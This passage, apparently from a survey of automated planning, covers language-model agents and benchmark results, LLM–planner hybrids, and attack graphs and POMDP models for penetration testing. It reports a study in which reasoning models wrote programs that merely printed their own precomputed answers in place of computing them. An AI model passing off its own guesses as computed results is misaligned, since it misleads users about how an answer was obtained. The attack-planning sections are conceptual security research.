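A plan written in advance works if the description is complete. If the model has to find out where the parcel is, it has to act before it can finish the plan. A language-model agent does this in a loop. The surrounding program gives the model a goal and a set of tools, such as one that looks up a parcel and one that sends the van to a town. The model writes a line or two of reasoning and a request to use one tool. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model uses the longer text to write its next request. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a step limit. This arrangement is called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting.

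Many agents split the goal into subtasks before they start. For the van, the subtasks might be to locate the parcel, fetch it and deliver it. This resembles a hierarchical task network, except that the model produces the breakdown and no expert has checked that it includes refuelling. The agent revises its plan as it goes. If the lookup shows the parcel at B instead of A, the agent can next ask to load it there. Remote Agent compared each result with a predicted state, whereas a language-model agent can notice that something has gone wrong only through its own reading of the text.

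The text a language model reads while planning grows with every step, which can cause errors. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) trained small models from scratch and gave them only the information needed for each step. The models solved more than 99% of new Blocksworld problems. Futuhi and Sturtevant also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that irrelevant text raises the chance of error as a plan gets longer. Their models can solve only the kinds of puzzles they trained on.

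*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents on 327 retail tasks with 1,665 tools. Each tool takes some kinds of information and returns others. For example, a tool might take a product and a shop and return the stock of that product at that shop. An agent can't see the whole list of tools, so it describes the tool it wants, and a search returns at most 30 candidates. Each task requires at least five tool calls, and the agent has 100 turns.

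This is the easy kind of planning problem, one without deletions, because an agent never loses information it has obtained. Liu and colleagues used a program with the full list of tools to work out the solutions. The problem is hard for the agents because they see only a few of the possible actions at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77.1% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1% and GPT-5.4 51.9%, while the two smallest models completed none.

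Liu and colleagues then replaced some of the necessary tools with faulty or misleading ones, always leaving at least one working route to the answer. GPT-5.4's success rate fell to about 30% when only one working route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest one. Tools that returned wrong values without an error message hurt performance the most.

In 72% of GPT-5.4's failed attempts with every necessary tool available, the agent made some progress, took a step that did not help, and never made progress again. Across the four models analysed, 78% of the unhelpful steps in failed attempts came after the search had already returned a tool that would have helped. The models therefore had more trouble choosing among the tools they had found than finding them.

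### Broken preconditions and impossible goals

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) compared planning in advance with planning while acting on the same 50 tasks. They described each task to the models in English and checked every action against a hidden PDDL version. GPT-4o, the best of their four models, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance, but only 40% when it planned while acting.

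The agents did worse than models that planned in advance, although an agent could always have matched such a model by looking up the full task in four calls, writing a plan and carrying it out. The agents mostly chose one action at a time and checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. An action with a false precondition ended the attempt, which accounted for 84% of failures. Adding a second copy of the model as a critic did not help, because the critic read the same text and could not look at the state either.

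All four models in that study are old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues excluded reasoning models because the techniques they tested were designed for models without built-in reasoning. For newer models, the closest figure is PlanBench-XL's share of invalid tool calls, which includes calls that need information the agent does not have. It was 0.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.3% for GPT-5.4 and 51.7% for the small GPT-5.4-Mini. The tasks are different, but these figures suggest that the strongest agents now rarely make this mistake.

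Researchers have less evidence of progress on recognising goals that no plan can reach. This ability matters in network security, where a defender may want to establish that an intruder has no route to a database. The older models recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 attempts. In the o1 study, o1-preview recognised 27 of 100 impossible Blocksworld problems and wrote a full plan for 54. On problems with random names, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Corrêa and colleagues measured only how many plans the newer models found.

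### Railway puzzles

In *Seeing Is Not Planning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can complete a plan before anything moves, using puzzles in the style of the video game *Railbound*. The model sees a picture of a railway with gaps and adds a limited number of track pieces. A simulator then moves all the cars at once, and they must reach the engine in the right order without colliding. If the layout fails, the model sees pictures of what went wrong and can submit another, up to five in total. It has no tools and cannot run code.

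This study includes newer models than the others. On 200 hard puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30.5% on the first attempt and 59.5% within five. GPT-6 Astra solved 39.5% within five, and none of the other seven models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, exceeded 10%. On 1,000 mostly easier puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 90.9% within five attempts. The search program that Li and colleagues wrote to build and grade the puzzles solved 992 of those 1,000, with a limit of ten minutes per puzzle.

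Li and colleagues studied a weaker model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 180 puzzles to find out why plans failed. It copied 97.2% of the boards without error. Given a correct layout as text, it predicted all four requested future states in 91.3% of cases. But only 22.8% of its own first layouts worked. Reading a board and following a given plan are much easier than choosing pieces that work together, because a track that suits one car can delay or misdirect another.

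Repair was difficult for the same reason. After 417 failed layouts, the model's next attempt fixed the reported fault 175 times, but only 43 of those new layouts solved the puzzle, and the other 132 failed somewhere else. Showing the model its mistake worked no better than having it start afresh when Li and colleagues allowed both methods the same amount of text.

### Models that write the problem description

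Language models are good at reading English and classical planners are good at search, so researchers have combined them in several ways, including for penetration testing. In one, the model translates a request into PDDL and a planner finds the plan. The plan is valid for the translated problem, but the translation may not match what the user meant.

The translation is often good when the model has only a small part to write. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) supplied the actions, objects and starting state, and had models translate only the goal. GPT-4.1 and two models each from Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 families scored between 0.92 and 0.96. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a system for writing whole descriptions, in which the model makes small corrections based on error messages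 from a validator and a planner. These messages can expose a description that makes no sense, but not a coherent description of the wrong problem.

A less obvious risk with reasoning models is that they may solve the problem themselves and write the answer into the program. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three models to turn scheduling, logic and Blocksworld problems into programs. In 85% of the attempts, the model's reasoning included some of the search that the program was supposed to do. Usually the program still computed the answer itself, so the model's search was only wasted effort. But 9% of the programs contained at least part of the model's answer, and 47 of them simply printed it.

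A program that prints the model's answer looks as reliable as one that computes its own, as long as the model's answer is right. When the model's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, compared with 32% of the programs that did their own search. Printed answers were rare, and 40 of the 47 came from one model working on one type of problem in Python. Amonkar and colleagues also removed 97% of the redundant solving, without reducing accuracy, by hiding the actual values from the model and giving them to the program only when it ran.

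### Models that write heuristics

A model can also help with the search. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) has a model write a heuristic for one domain as a short Python program. The model receives the domain's PDDL file, two example tasks and sample heuristics from other domains, and writes 25 candidates. The researchers test each candidate on small training tasks with greedy best-first search and keep the one that solves the most tasks. They then use it for every other task in the domain without calling the model again.

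A bad heuristic slows this search, but it can't make a plan invalid, because the planner still checks every precondition. On 720 large tasks from eight domains, the same planner solved 373 with heuristics written by DeepSeek-R1 and 243 with the FF heuristic. All the experiments cost about $7 in model fees.

The largest gains were in Blocksworld, where DeepSeek-R1's heuristic solved 66 tasks to FF's 24, and in the Spanner domain, where it solved 70 to FF's 30. In Spanner, a worker walks down a corridor collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the far end. Each spanner works once, and the worker can't turn back, so leaving a needed spanner behind is a dead end. FF's heuristic misses these dead ends because it treats one spanner as enough for every nut, but a heuristic written for the domain can count the spanners. On a floor-painting domain, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic did worse than FF, solving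 4 tasks to FF's 10.

The approach also works on problems with quantities such as fuel. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes these problems in an ordinary programming language, which helps with rules that are awkward to write in PDDL. Its method often matches the best numeric planners.

A model can go further and write a policy, a program meant to solve any problem in a domain. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) let the policy choose only actions applicable in the current state, and their system picks an applicable action at random if the policy names any other. Every plan that reaches the goal is therefore valid, but the policy alone may run forever without reaching it. To restore completeness, they use the policy to suggest states to a best-first search, which eventually considers all the other states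 too.

### Models that propose plans

In the third combination, which Kambhampati and colleagues call LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a plan, and one or more checking programs accept it or list its faults. The faults go back to the model, which tries again until the checkers accept a plan or the attempts run out. Every accepted plan is valid by the checkers' rules, so the system is sound even though the model isn't. The system can still fail to find a plan, because the model may never propose a correct one.

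With VAL as the checker and up to 15 rounds, Kambhampati and colleagues reached 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics, but only about 10% on Blocksworld with misleading names. GPT-4 solves roughly one in three Blocksworld problems on a single attempt. If each of 15 independent attempts had that chance, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. The measured 82% suggests that the model could not solve some problems however often it tried. Stronger models propose better plans, and Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that checkers also improved the results of o1 models.

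A classical planner usually needs less computation when a PDDL description exists. Checkers have an advantage when nobody can write that description, because each one can test a single requirement and take whatever form suits it. For a travel-planning test, Kambhampati and colleagues wrote separate checkers for rules such as keeping to a budget. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the best earlier method had succeeded on 0.7% of the trips. The checkers raised this to roughly 4% in ten rounds.

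## Network attacks as planning problems

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a network, meant to find weaknesses before an intruder does. According to *penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one. A weakness in a database server may be harmless while only three office computers can connect to it, but it becomes serious once an intruder controls one of them. The tester therefore has to work out which steps make others possible.

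Network intrusions suit automated planning because each step requires some access and gives more. To take over a machine, an intruder typically needs control of another machine that can connect to it, and the target must have a weakness that lets the intruder in. In a planning model, these requirements are preconditions, and control of the new machine is an effect. Sarraute (2013) points out in *Automated Attack Planning* that penetration testers use basically the same tools and methods as unauthorised intruders and document them better. A model of an intrusion can therefore start from what testers do.

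### Four machines

Suppose that a company has four machines, W, P, Q and D. Only W is reachable from the internet. W can connect to P and Q, and both of those can connect to D, which holds the company's data. Suppose also that every machine has a weakness that anyone able to connect to it can use. There are then four facts, one for the control of each machine, and five actions:

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
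|---|---|---|
| take W from outside | none | intruder controls W |
| take P from W | intruder controls W | intruder controls P |
| take Q from W | intruder controls W | intruder controls Q |
| take D from P | intruder controls P | intruder controls D |
| take D from Q | intruder controls Q | intruder controls D |

At the start the intruder controls nothing, and the goal is to control D. The two shortest plans have three steps each, one through P and one through Q.

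An attack graph shows all the possibilities. In its original form, each node is a state and each arrow is a step from one state to another. In this example, the graph starts where the intruder controls nothing, and a single arrow leads to {W}. From {W}, one arrow leads to {W, P} and another to {W, Q}. An intruder with W and P can take Q or D next, and one with W and Q can take P or D. Any further steps end in control of all four machines. The graph has eight nodes, and every route to D passes through W, which helps in choosing what to fix.

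Four machines have 2^4 = 16 subsets, half of which are unreachable here. Each additional machine doubles the number of subsets, so 20 machines have about a million and 100 have more than 10^30. The number of states grows faster if the graph records separately whether the intruder has used each weakness. *A Survey on Penetration Path Planning in Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) gives the size of such a graph as up to 2^(M×N) states for N machines with M weaknesses each, which is over a billion for ten machines with three weaknesses each.

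### The first attack graphs

Swiler and Phillips (1998), in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, developed the idea at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, and credited the basic notion to their colleague Fred Cohen. Existing scanning programs checked a machine against a list of known problems, but gave no indication of how an intruder might combine them. Swiler and Phillips proposed a program with three inputs:

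- a set of templates, which describe the individual steps of known attacks and the conditions each step needs;
- a configuration file, which describes the machines and how they are connected;
- an attacker profile, which describes the assumed intruder's skill and equipment.

The program starts from the goal and looks for attack templates that end there. It fills in the actual machines, drops any step whose conditions do not hold, and then looks for steps that lead to the ones it has kept. The templates come from known attacks, but a route that combines several may be new.

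Each arrow in the graph has a cost or a probability of success. If the steps succeed independently, using −ln p as the cost again gives the most likely route the lowest total cost. Suppose that, once the intruder has W, taking P works 50% of the time and taking D from P works 90% of the time, while taking Q works 80% of the time and taking D from Q works 50% of the time. The route through P succeeds with probability 0.45 and the one through Q with probability 0.40, although Q is easier to take than P. These probabilities are estimates, and a small error could reverse the order. Swiler and Phillips therefore recommended computing all the routes close to the best and treating the steps they share as the network's vulnerable points.

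Their work was mostly a design. They had not yet generated a graph of realistic size, and they wrote that creating a node for every subset of machines would be impossible even for small systems. They suggested grouping machines, but the problem remained. In 2002, a group led by Oleg Sheyner used a model checker, the type of program that NASA had used on Remote Agent, to generate a complete attack graph for five machines and eight kinds of attack. This took two hours, and the graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 arrows.

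### Access that is never lost

Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002), in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, avoided this growth with an assumption they called monotonicity: no step an intruder takes ever prevents another step, so access once gained is never lost. Taking another machine then never hurts the intruder, so a program doesn't need to consider separately the intruder who took P and the one who took Q. It can assume that the intruder takes everything available and track it all in one growing set.

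In the example, the first round adds W, the second adds P and Q, and the third adds D. If a machine takes at least k steps to reach, round k adds it. The process stops when a round adds no machines, so a network of n machines has at most n rounds of growth. With 100 machines, each round checks at most about 10,000 connections, so each kind of attack needs at most about a million checks, instead of a search through 10^30 subsets.

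Real models also include facts about software, passwords and connections, and the same argument applies to them. Ammann and colleagues showed that with A facts and E possible steps, the work is at most proportional to A² × E. Sheyner's example used 229 true-or-false facts, so Ammann's graph would need at most 229 nodes, each listing the steps that can make one fact true.

Planning researchers already knew this simplification as the problem without deletions. Hoffmann remarks in *Simulated Penetration Testing* (2015) that Ammann and colleagues had reinvented the layered graph from which the FF planner extracts its estimates. FF can use that graph only as a guide, but in network security the simplified problem can replace the real one, because an intruder who moves from W to P usually still controls W.

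The assumption does not always hold, because an attack may crash the program it targets or use up a resource on the machine that a later step needs. Ammann and colleagues argued that such cases rarely matter, since an intruder with full control of a machine can usually restart the program and can often switch a scarce resource back and forth between two uses. Their laboratory had spent more than a year encoding attacks from training sessions for penetration testers, and had found none that violated the assumption more seriously than these examples. They admitted that this was "hardly a guarantee".

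Detection is a more serious exception, because a detected intruder may lose all access at once, and the model leaves this out. A failed attack can also make other routes useless. For example, if a failed attack from P crashes D, the route through Q no longer works, but a model without losses still includes it.

### Why the cheapest attack is hard to find

The rounds show whether D is reachable. If it is, a program can work backwards from D to find an attack with no unnecessary steps, and Ammann and colleagues showed that this is quick. That attack may not have the fewest steps possible, and finding one that does is NP-complete in general.

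Finding the lowest-cost attack on a single target is easy in a network like the example. Each step requires control of one machine and gives control of one other, so the attack is a shortest path, which a program can find as it would a route on a road map. The problem becomes harder when one step can serve several purposes. Suppose the company has another intermediate machine, R, which W can also connect to, and a second target, E, which an intruder can take from Q or R. The cost is 3 for taking Q, 2 for P or R, and 1 for any other machine.

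| Goal | Cheapest attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| D only | W, P, D | 4 |
| E only | W, R, E | 4 |
| D and E | W, Q, D, E | 6 |

Combining the two separate attacks would have a total cost of 7, because it uses both P and R. The lowest-cost joint attack goes through Q, which neither separate attack uses, so solving for each target alone does not find it.

With many targets and many intermediate machines, the planner has to find the set of intermediate machines that together lead to all the targets at the lowest cost. This problem includes set cover, a standard NP-hard problem. Thirty intermediate machines have about a billion combinations, and every known method has to examine a vast number of them in the worst case. Planning for a single target can be just as hard if the last step requires several things at once, such as passwords stored on different machines.

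A planner that accepts any valid plan avoids this difficulty. In a model where the attacker never loses what it has gained, a program that takes over every machine it can will reach every reachable target, though it may take over many machines it doesn't need.

### Insider attacks

According to Hoffmann, *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning* (Boddy, Gohde and colleagues, 2005) first brought the subject to the planning community. Boddy's team, at Adventium Labs in Minneapolis, worked on the threat from malicious insiders, who already have legitimate access to a system. An insider can combine technical steps with physical and social ones, such as entering a colleague's office or sending a misleading email. Their PDDL model therefore included people, rooms, locks and keys as well as computers, and recorded which employees trusted each other's instructions.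 It had 56 actions and 124 kinds of fact.

The test scenario had four computers, a firewall, an insider, an ordinary user and an administrator. The insider's goal was to read a secret document. The planner was Metric-FF, Hoffmann's extension of FF to problems with numbers, so the user could ask for a plan with a low risk of detection. After each plan, the researchers changed a line or two of the model to represent a countermeasure that blocked it, and ran the planner again. The planner found seven plans this way before it could find no more. The researchers then assumed that the administrator was also malicious, and the planner found two more plans.

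The nine plans had between 18 and 44 steps, and the planner found each in 0.67 to 4.77 seconds. The shortest was a physical attack, in which the insider read the document on a colleague's screen. The longest took the most time because FF's hill-climbing failed and the planner had to switch to a slower, complete search. Boddy and colleagues compared these times with the two hours that Sheyner's graph took, but they did not run both methods on the same problem. The outputs also differ, since an attack graph contains every route and a planner returns one. Asking the planner for more plans helps little because it tends to return the same plan with irrelevant steps added.

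Boddy and colleagues did not assume that access, once gained, is never lost. They doubted that this assumption suited a model that includes people and buildings, since a person can be in only one room at a time. They also rejected hierarchical task networks because they wanted the planner to find combinations of actions that no expert had written down.

Grounding limited the size of the model. One action had nine variables, so with only three candidates for each it would have had 19,683 versions. The researchers split such actions into smaller ones by hand. Even so, a problem with 231 objects produced almost 200,000 versions of actions and took 157 seconds, mostly because the computer ran out of memory. Security experts who reviewed the work thought a realistic model would need to be about ten times larger, with plans at least twice as long. A version of the model became one of the test domains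 of the 2008 planning competition.

### Core Security's planner

Core Security Technologies, a company with its research laboratory in Buenos Aires, started instead from a product it already sold, a penetration testing tool called Core Impact with a large library of ready-made attack modules. Users had to know which module to try on which machine, and Sarraute, who worked at the company, recalls that the research began with the question of how to make the tool easier to use. In 2003 the company's researchers published a model that described an attack in terms of goals, actions and assets, and treated gathering information as part of the attack. An asset is anything an intruder may need along the way, such as access to a machine or information about it.

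The planner came later. Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte (2013), in *Attack Planning in the Real World*, describe a system that they first presented in 2010 and that has three parts:

- The testing tool holds the attack modules, with the conditions under which each one works, and a record of what the tester has learned about the network.
- A translator turns the modules into a PDDL domain file and the record of the network into a problem file.
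- The planner reads both files and returns a plan, which the testing tool then carries out on the network.

The tool had about 700 modules in March 2010, and the translator used the almost 300 that work from one machine against another. A module that works on several operating systems needs a separate action for each, so the translator generated about 1,800 actions, in a domain file of up to 28,000 lines. Each action was weighted by its module's average running time in the company's own tests, so the planner looked for an attack that would finish quickly.

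The researchers tested two off-the-shelf planners, Metric-FF and SGPlan, on simulated networks of desktop computers and servers. SGPlan divides a problem into parts and solves each with a modified Metric-FF. Lucángeli Obes and Sarraute (2010) give some of the exact figures in slides with the same title as the paper. In the tests below, the planner had 1,600 actions to choose from.

| Test | Planner | Time | Memory |
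|---|---|---|---|
| 480 machines, one intermediate machine on the way | SGPlan | 25 seconds | under 4 GB |
| 120 machines, 20 intermediate machines in a row | SGPlan | 1.45 seconds | 100 MB |
| 200 machines, 100 of them targets | Metric-FF | 5.5 seconds | 1,075 MB |

Earlier attack-graph programs had mostly handled fewer than 20 machines, according to a 2005 review that Lucangeli Obes and colleagues cite. Planners do better because they build only the part of the graph that their search reaches. The number of machines mattered more than the length of the attack. Doubling the number of actions from 720 to 1,440 raised running time by 163% for Metric-FF and 124% for SGPlan, not far from proportional. Metric-FF did better than SGPlan in the test with 100 targets, where SGPlan's method of dividing the problem seems to have become a disadvantage.

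Hoffmann's analysis of the model makes these results less surprising. The actions never delete anything, and apart from fixed facts about the network, each one requires control of a single machine and gives control of another. With one target, the 1,800 actions and 28,000 lines describe a shortest-path problem, which a much simpler program could solve. With 100 targets, finding the quickest attack is NP-hard, but neither planner guarantees finding it. A fast result here therefore doesn't show that planners can handle intrusions with more complicated steps, such as those in Boddy and colleagues' model.

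Hoffmann, who advised the company, explains that it used a planner anyway because adopting an existing one cost less than writing a new program, it could handle several targets, and the company could later add more complicated actions without replacing it. The company also extended Metric-FF to return several attacks for a person to choose from. Core Impact has used attack planning commercially since 2010. According to Hoffmann, attack planning has been useful mainly for showing security staff where the most critical problems in a very large network may be, rather than for carrying out the attacks.

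The system's main weakness was that it needed a map of the network before it could plan. The 2003 model included information gathering in the attack, but the 2010 planner needed it done beforehand. In practice, the tool scanned the network first and gave the planner the most plausible description of each machine. Hoffmann considers this optimistic even for a company testing its own network, because the company may know how its machines are connected but can't keep track of how every user has set up each one. An outside intruder knows much less about the network.

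The planner also treated every action as certain to succeed, although even well-tested attack modules sometimes fail. Core Impact partly compensated by giving a higher cost to modules with a poor success record. This makes the planner prefer reliable steps, but it doesn't provide a fallback when one fails. The published measurements cover planning time and memory, not how often the plans worked. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues left planning with incomplete knowledge of the network to future work, and suggested using probabilities or testing guesses about the network one after another.

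### Keeping the model current

A planner finds only the attacks that its model allows, and networks change all the time. Suppose the company repairs P and Q, and an employee then connects a new machine, R, to both W and D. If nobody adds R to the model, a complete planner will correctly find no route to D in the model, but an intruder can get there through R. Hoffmann therefore warns that the absence of a plan does not prove that a network is safe.

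Swiler and Phillips anticipated in 1998 that maintaining the configuration file by hand would be tedious and error-prone enough to limit the usefulness of the whole system. They proposed a program on each machine that would report its settings to a central server. Because an up-to-date list of a network's weaknesses would also help an intruder, they suggested keeping the file online only while an administrator is running an analysis.

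Boddy and colleagues found that a very abstract model of a network gives trivial plans, in which the attacker takes over the server and reads the document. A very detailed model takes a lot of work to build and quickly goes out of date, since even a minor change to the network means extensive rework. They settled for a level of detail in between, at which the model can show that a weakness might exist but not that it does.

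The modeler also has to add new kinds of attack, and adding one may mean changing many existing actions. In one of Boddy and colleagues' examples, the new action lets an attacker recover secrets from a computer's temporary storage. The action is useless unless the modeler also marks every existing action that might leave a secret there.

Core Security avoided much of this work by generating actions from modules that its staff were writing anyway, but its planner then covered only the weaknesses for which the company had a module. The US National Vulnerability Database recorded 25,096 new vulnerabilities in 2022, according to *A Survey on Penetration Path Planning in Automated Penetration Testing*. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly use language models to write the descriptions. In the best results in *CVE2AP* (Cui, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026), 86.9%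 of the generated descriptions were valid PDDL and a planner could solve 78.6%.

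## Attack planning with incomplete knowledge

Core Security's planner started with a complete map of the network and assumed every step would succeed, but a real tester can't count on either.

Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013) point out in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* that checking every machine before planning takes time, adds network traffic and still leaves some uncertainty. A check may show which operating system a machine runs but not whether its user has installed a particular security update, which the next step may depend on.

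Attack steps rarely fail at random. If an attack needs a program that the machine doesn't have, a second attempt will fail too, and so will other attacks that need the same program. A good tester infers the cause and tries something else.

### Hoffmann's classification

In 2015 Hoffmann classified models of penetration testing by what the attacker is uncertain about and by how far attack steps can affect one another. Three options for each give nine kinds of model:

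| Uncertainty about | Steps only lead from machine to machine | Steps can need several things but never destroy any | Steps can also destroy things |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | Core Security's planner | Ammann and colleagues' attack graphs | Boddy and colleagues' insider model |
| whether a step works | sketched by Hoffmann | one published model | no published model |
| the network itself | sketched by Hoffmann | no published model | Sarraute and colleagues' POMDP |

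If each step only leads from one machine to another, the best attack on a single target is a shortest path. To represent a login that needs passwords from two different machines, the model must allow steps with several requirements. Attacks that crash their target need the most general kind of model, which makes finding an attack as hard as planning in general.

Leaving out uncertainty makes a model fast and easy to fill in, but its attacker knows too much. In *Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning*, Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues (2018) argue that the resulting attack may take much less effort than any real one and draw attention to a weakness that a real intruder would probably never find.

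A compromise is to give each attack a probability of success, which makes the problem an MDP. Core Security's tool already recorded how often each of its attack modules worked on similar-looking machines, so these probabilities could be estimated from its data. Sarraute used such probabilities in a planner that handled networks of up to 1,000 machines, but it needed strong assumptions about the independence of different attacks.

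The probabilities in such a model never change, so the planner can't use a failed attack to revise its estimates for similar ones. The model also overestimates the value of repeating an attack. If an attack has a 30% chance of success and the attacker may repeat it, the model gives a 97% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. In reality the attack either works on the machine or doesn't, so repeating it is pointless. Hoffmann's remedy is to allow each attack only once on each target.

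Hoffmann compared the simplest models with uncertainty to the Canadian Traveller Problem, in which a driver has a map but doesn't know which roads are blocked. The van with a possibly blocked road from B to C is a small example. An intruder who fails to get from W to P still controls W and, unlike the van, can try Q without going back. He called this version the Canadian Hacker Problem.

If the uncertainty is about the network, the planner can update its model of the network after every check and every failure. This is the most realistic option, but it requires the most computation and information.

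### Penetration testing as a POMDP

Sarraute and colleagues modelled penetration testing as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the attacker tracks the probability of each state the network might be in. In one of their examples, an attacker knows two attacks on a single machine, each aimed at a different program. Each program may be absent, present but not vulnerable, or present and vulnerable, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. A protective feature that defeats both attacks is either on or off, which doubles the number of states to 18. Adding one state for a machine the attacker controls and one for giving up brings the total to 20.

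The attacker can check the machine, attack it or stop. The machine's state fully determines the result of each action, so the only uncertainty is in the attacker's knowledge of that state. Taking a machine earns a reward, and every check or attack has a penalty that reflects its duration and the risk of detection. Stopping has no penalty, so the attacker stops when no remaining action is worth its penalty.

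In the example, taking the machine is worth 100 and each action costs 10. Before the attacker tries anything, the second attack has about a 20% chance of success, so its expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. If the first attack fails, the protective feature is probably on, so the second attack's chance of success drops to about 5%, its expected value falls to −5, and the attacker stops. An MDP with fixed probabilities would keep the 20% estimate and continue.

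The model also determines when looking is better than acting. Suppose that a machine runs a certain service with probability 0.3. If it does, one attack works with probability 0.5, because it suits the machine's operating system, and another works with probability 0.3, because it suits a different system. Nothing works in the remaining cases. The target is again worth 100, and every check and every attack costs 10. The attacker could follow any of these strategies:

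| Strategy | Average cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| try both attacks without checking | 18.5 | 5.5 |
| check for the service, then try the attacks in turn | 14.5 | 9.5 |
| check for the service and, if it is there, identify the system | 15.4 | 8.6 |
| make both checks first in every case | 22.4 | 1.6 |

All four succeed 24% of the time. Checking for the service is worthwhile because a negative result rules out two attacks. If only one attack depended on the service, the check would be a waste, since trying the attack would reveal the same thing for the same effort. Identifying the system isn't worth 10 here because the more likely attack will often work anyway.

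*Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) describes a policy with the same pattern. The solver first checked for the service that the two most promising of four attacks needed. If it found the service, it attacked without identifying the operating system. The usual automated method made all the checks before launching any attack, as in the last row of the table.

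### Splitting the network

The weakness of the POMDP is its size, because each machine added to the network multiplies the number of states. When Sarraute and colleagues tested a single model for the whole network, they could handle at most seven machines, including the attacker's own. With eight, the model had 6,562 states and took up 71 megabytes, and the solver used up the computer's three gigabytes of memory while reading it.

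Solving time also depended on how long ago the last test was, and was longest at intermediate intervals. Soon after a test, little has changed, so the problem is easy. After a very long time, it is easy again because most programs have probably been updated to their latest version.

To handle larger networks, Sarraute and colleagues used a POMDP only for attacks on a single machine and combined the results. Real networks help here, because they consist of groups of machines that can all reach one another, with firewalls between the groups. The method works on four levels:

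- It splits the network wherever all routes pass through one group, and adds the expected value of everything behind that group to the reward for entering it.
- Where several routes lead to the same target, it evaluates each route separately and keeps the best.
- Within a group, it chooses which machine to attack first, since an attacker who controls one machine can reach the others without passing the firewall.
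- For each machine, it solves a small POMDP and stores the answer for reuse.

The four machines W, P, Q and D show how this works and what it misses. Suppose every attack costs 10, D is worth 100, and an attack on D works with probability 0.6 from either P or Q. Controlling either P or Q is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. If the attacks on P and Q each work with probability 0.5, the route through either one is worth 0.5 × 50 − 10 = 15. Every route passes through W, so the method adds 15 to the reward for taking W. If the attack on W works with probability 0.8, the whole intrusion is worth 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2.

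But an attacker who fails at P can still try Q. If the two attacks succeed or fail independently, this fallback makes the position at W worth 22.5 and the intrusion worth 8. The method keeps only the best route to each target, so it can underestimate an attack's value but never overestimates it. An administrator might therefore see a threat as smaller than it is.

Sarraute and colleagues measured how much value the split method lost by simulating each policy 2,000 times on networks of up to six machines, where they could still solve the full POMDP. The loss was 2% on average and 14.1% in the worst case. The average loss grew with the number of machines and reached 4.4% at six. With about 100 machines and 100 attacks, the split method always finished within 37 seconds, but the quality of its attacks at that size was unknown because there was nothing to compare them with. The test network followed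 a layout that Core Security used for its own testing and had only one place where several routes led to the same target.

The more important comparison for a company was with the classical planner it already used. Sarraute and colleagues proposed comparing their method with a policy that first runs extensive checks and then follows the classical plan for the most likely configuration, but they did not do so. The claim in their title, *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, therefore rests on worked examples like the ones above, which show a clear benefit but not how large it is in practice.

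### Where the probabilities come from

A POMDP needs an initial probability for every possible configuration of every machine, and wrong probabilities can produce a confident but wrong plan. Shmaryahu and colleagues consider this the most important weakness of the approach. They add that nobody knows how to quantify each machine's importance, although the numbers chosen can change the resulting attack unpredictably. Seven years later, in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) still listed the difficulty of obtaining probabilities in the real world among the main problems of POMDP planners.

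Sarraute and colleagues answered that companies test their networks regularly, so a tester already has some information. In their model, the initial belief combines the results of the last test with a model of how software changes. Each day, a program stays as it is, moves to the next version or jumps to the latest one, each with a fixed probability. If the protective feature was off at the last test and there is a 4% chance each day that someone turns it on, the chance that someone has turned it on after 30 days is 1 − 0.96^30, or about 71%.

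The attack descriptions came from Core Security's own database, but experts estimated the daily probabilities and the rewards by hand. The model assumes that the last test left no doubt about any machine and that users update their machines independently of one another, which is wrong wherever one administrator updates them all. Sarraute and colleagues called the model simplistic and said a realistic one was a research topic in its own right. Their approach applies only to a company that tests itself, since an outside intruder has no previous test to start from. Hoffmann, one of the three, wrote in 2015 that the question of how to obtain the initial belief was "still wide open".

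He also suggested a way to avoid inventing rewards. An analyst could give the attacker a budget and ask for the attack most likely to reach the target within it. Different budgets would then represent different kinds of intruder.

Shmaryahu and colleagues removed the probabilities and used contingent planning, in which the plan branches on what the attacker observes. The model lists the configurations that each machine might have, but not how likely each one is. An ordinary contingent planner has to reach the goal in every case, but in some of these configurations no attack works. The researchers therefore let the plan stop without reaching the goal, but only once the attacker has learned enough to know that every route to the target is closed.

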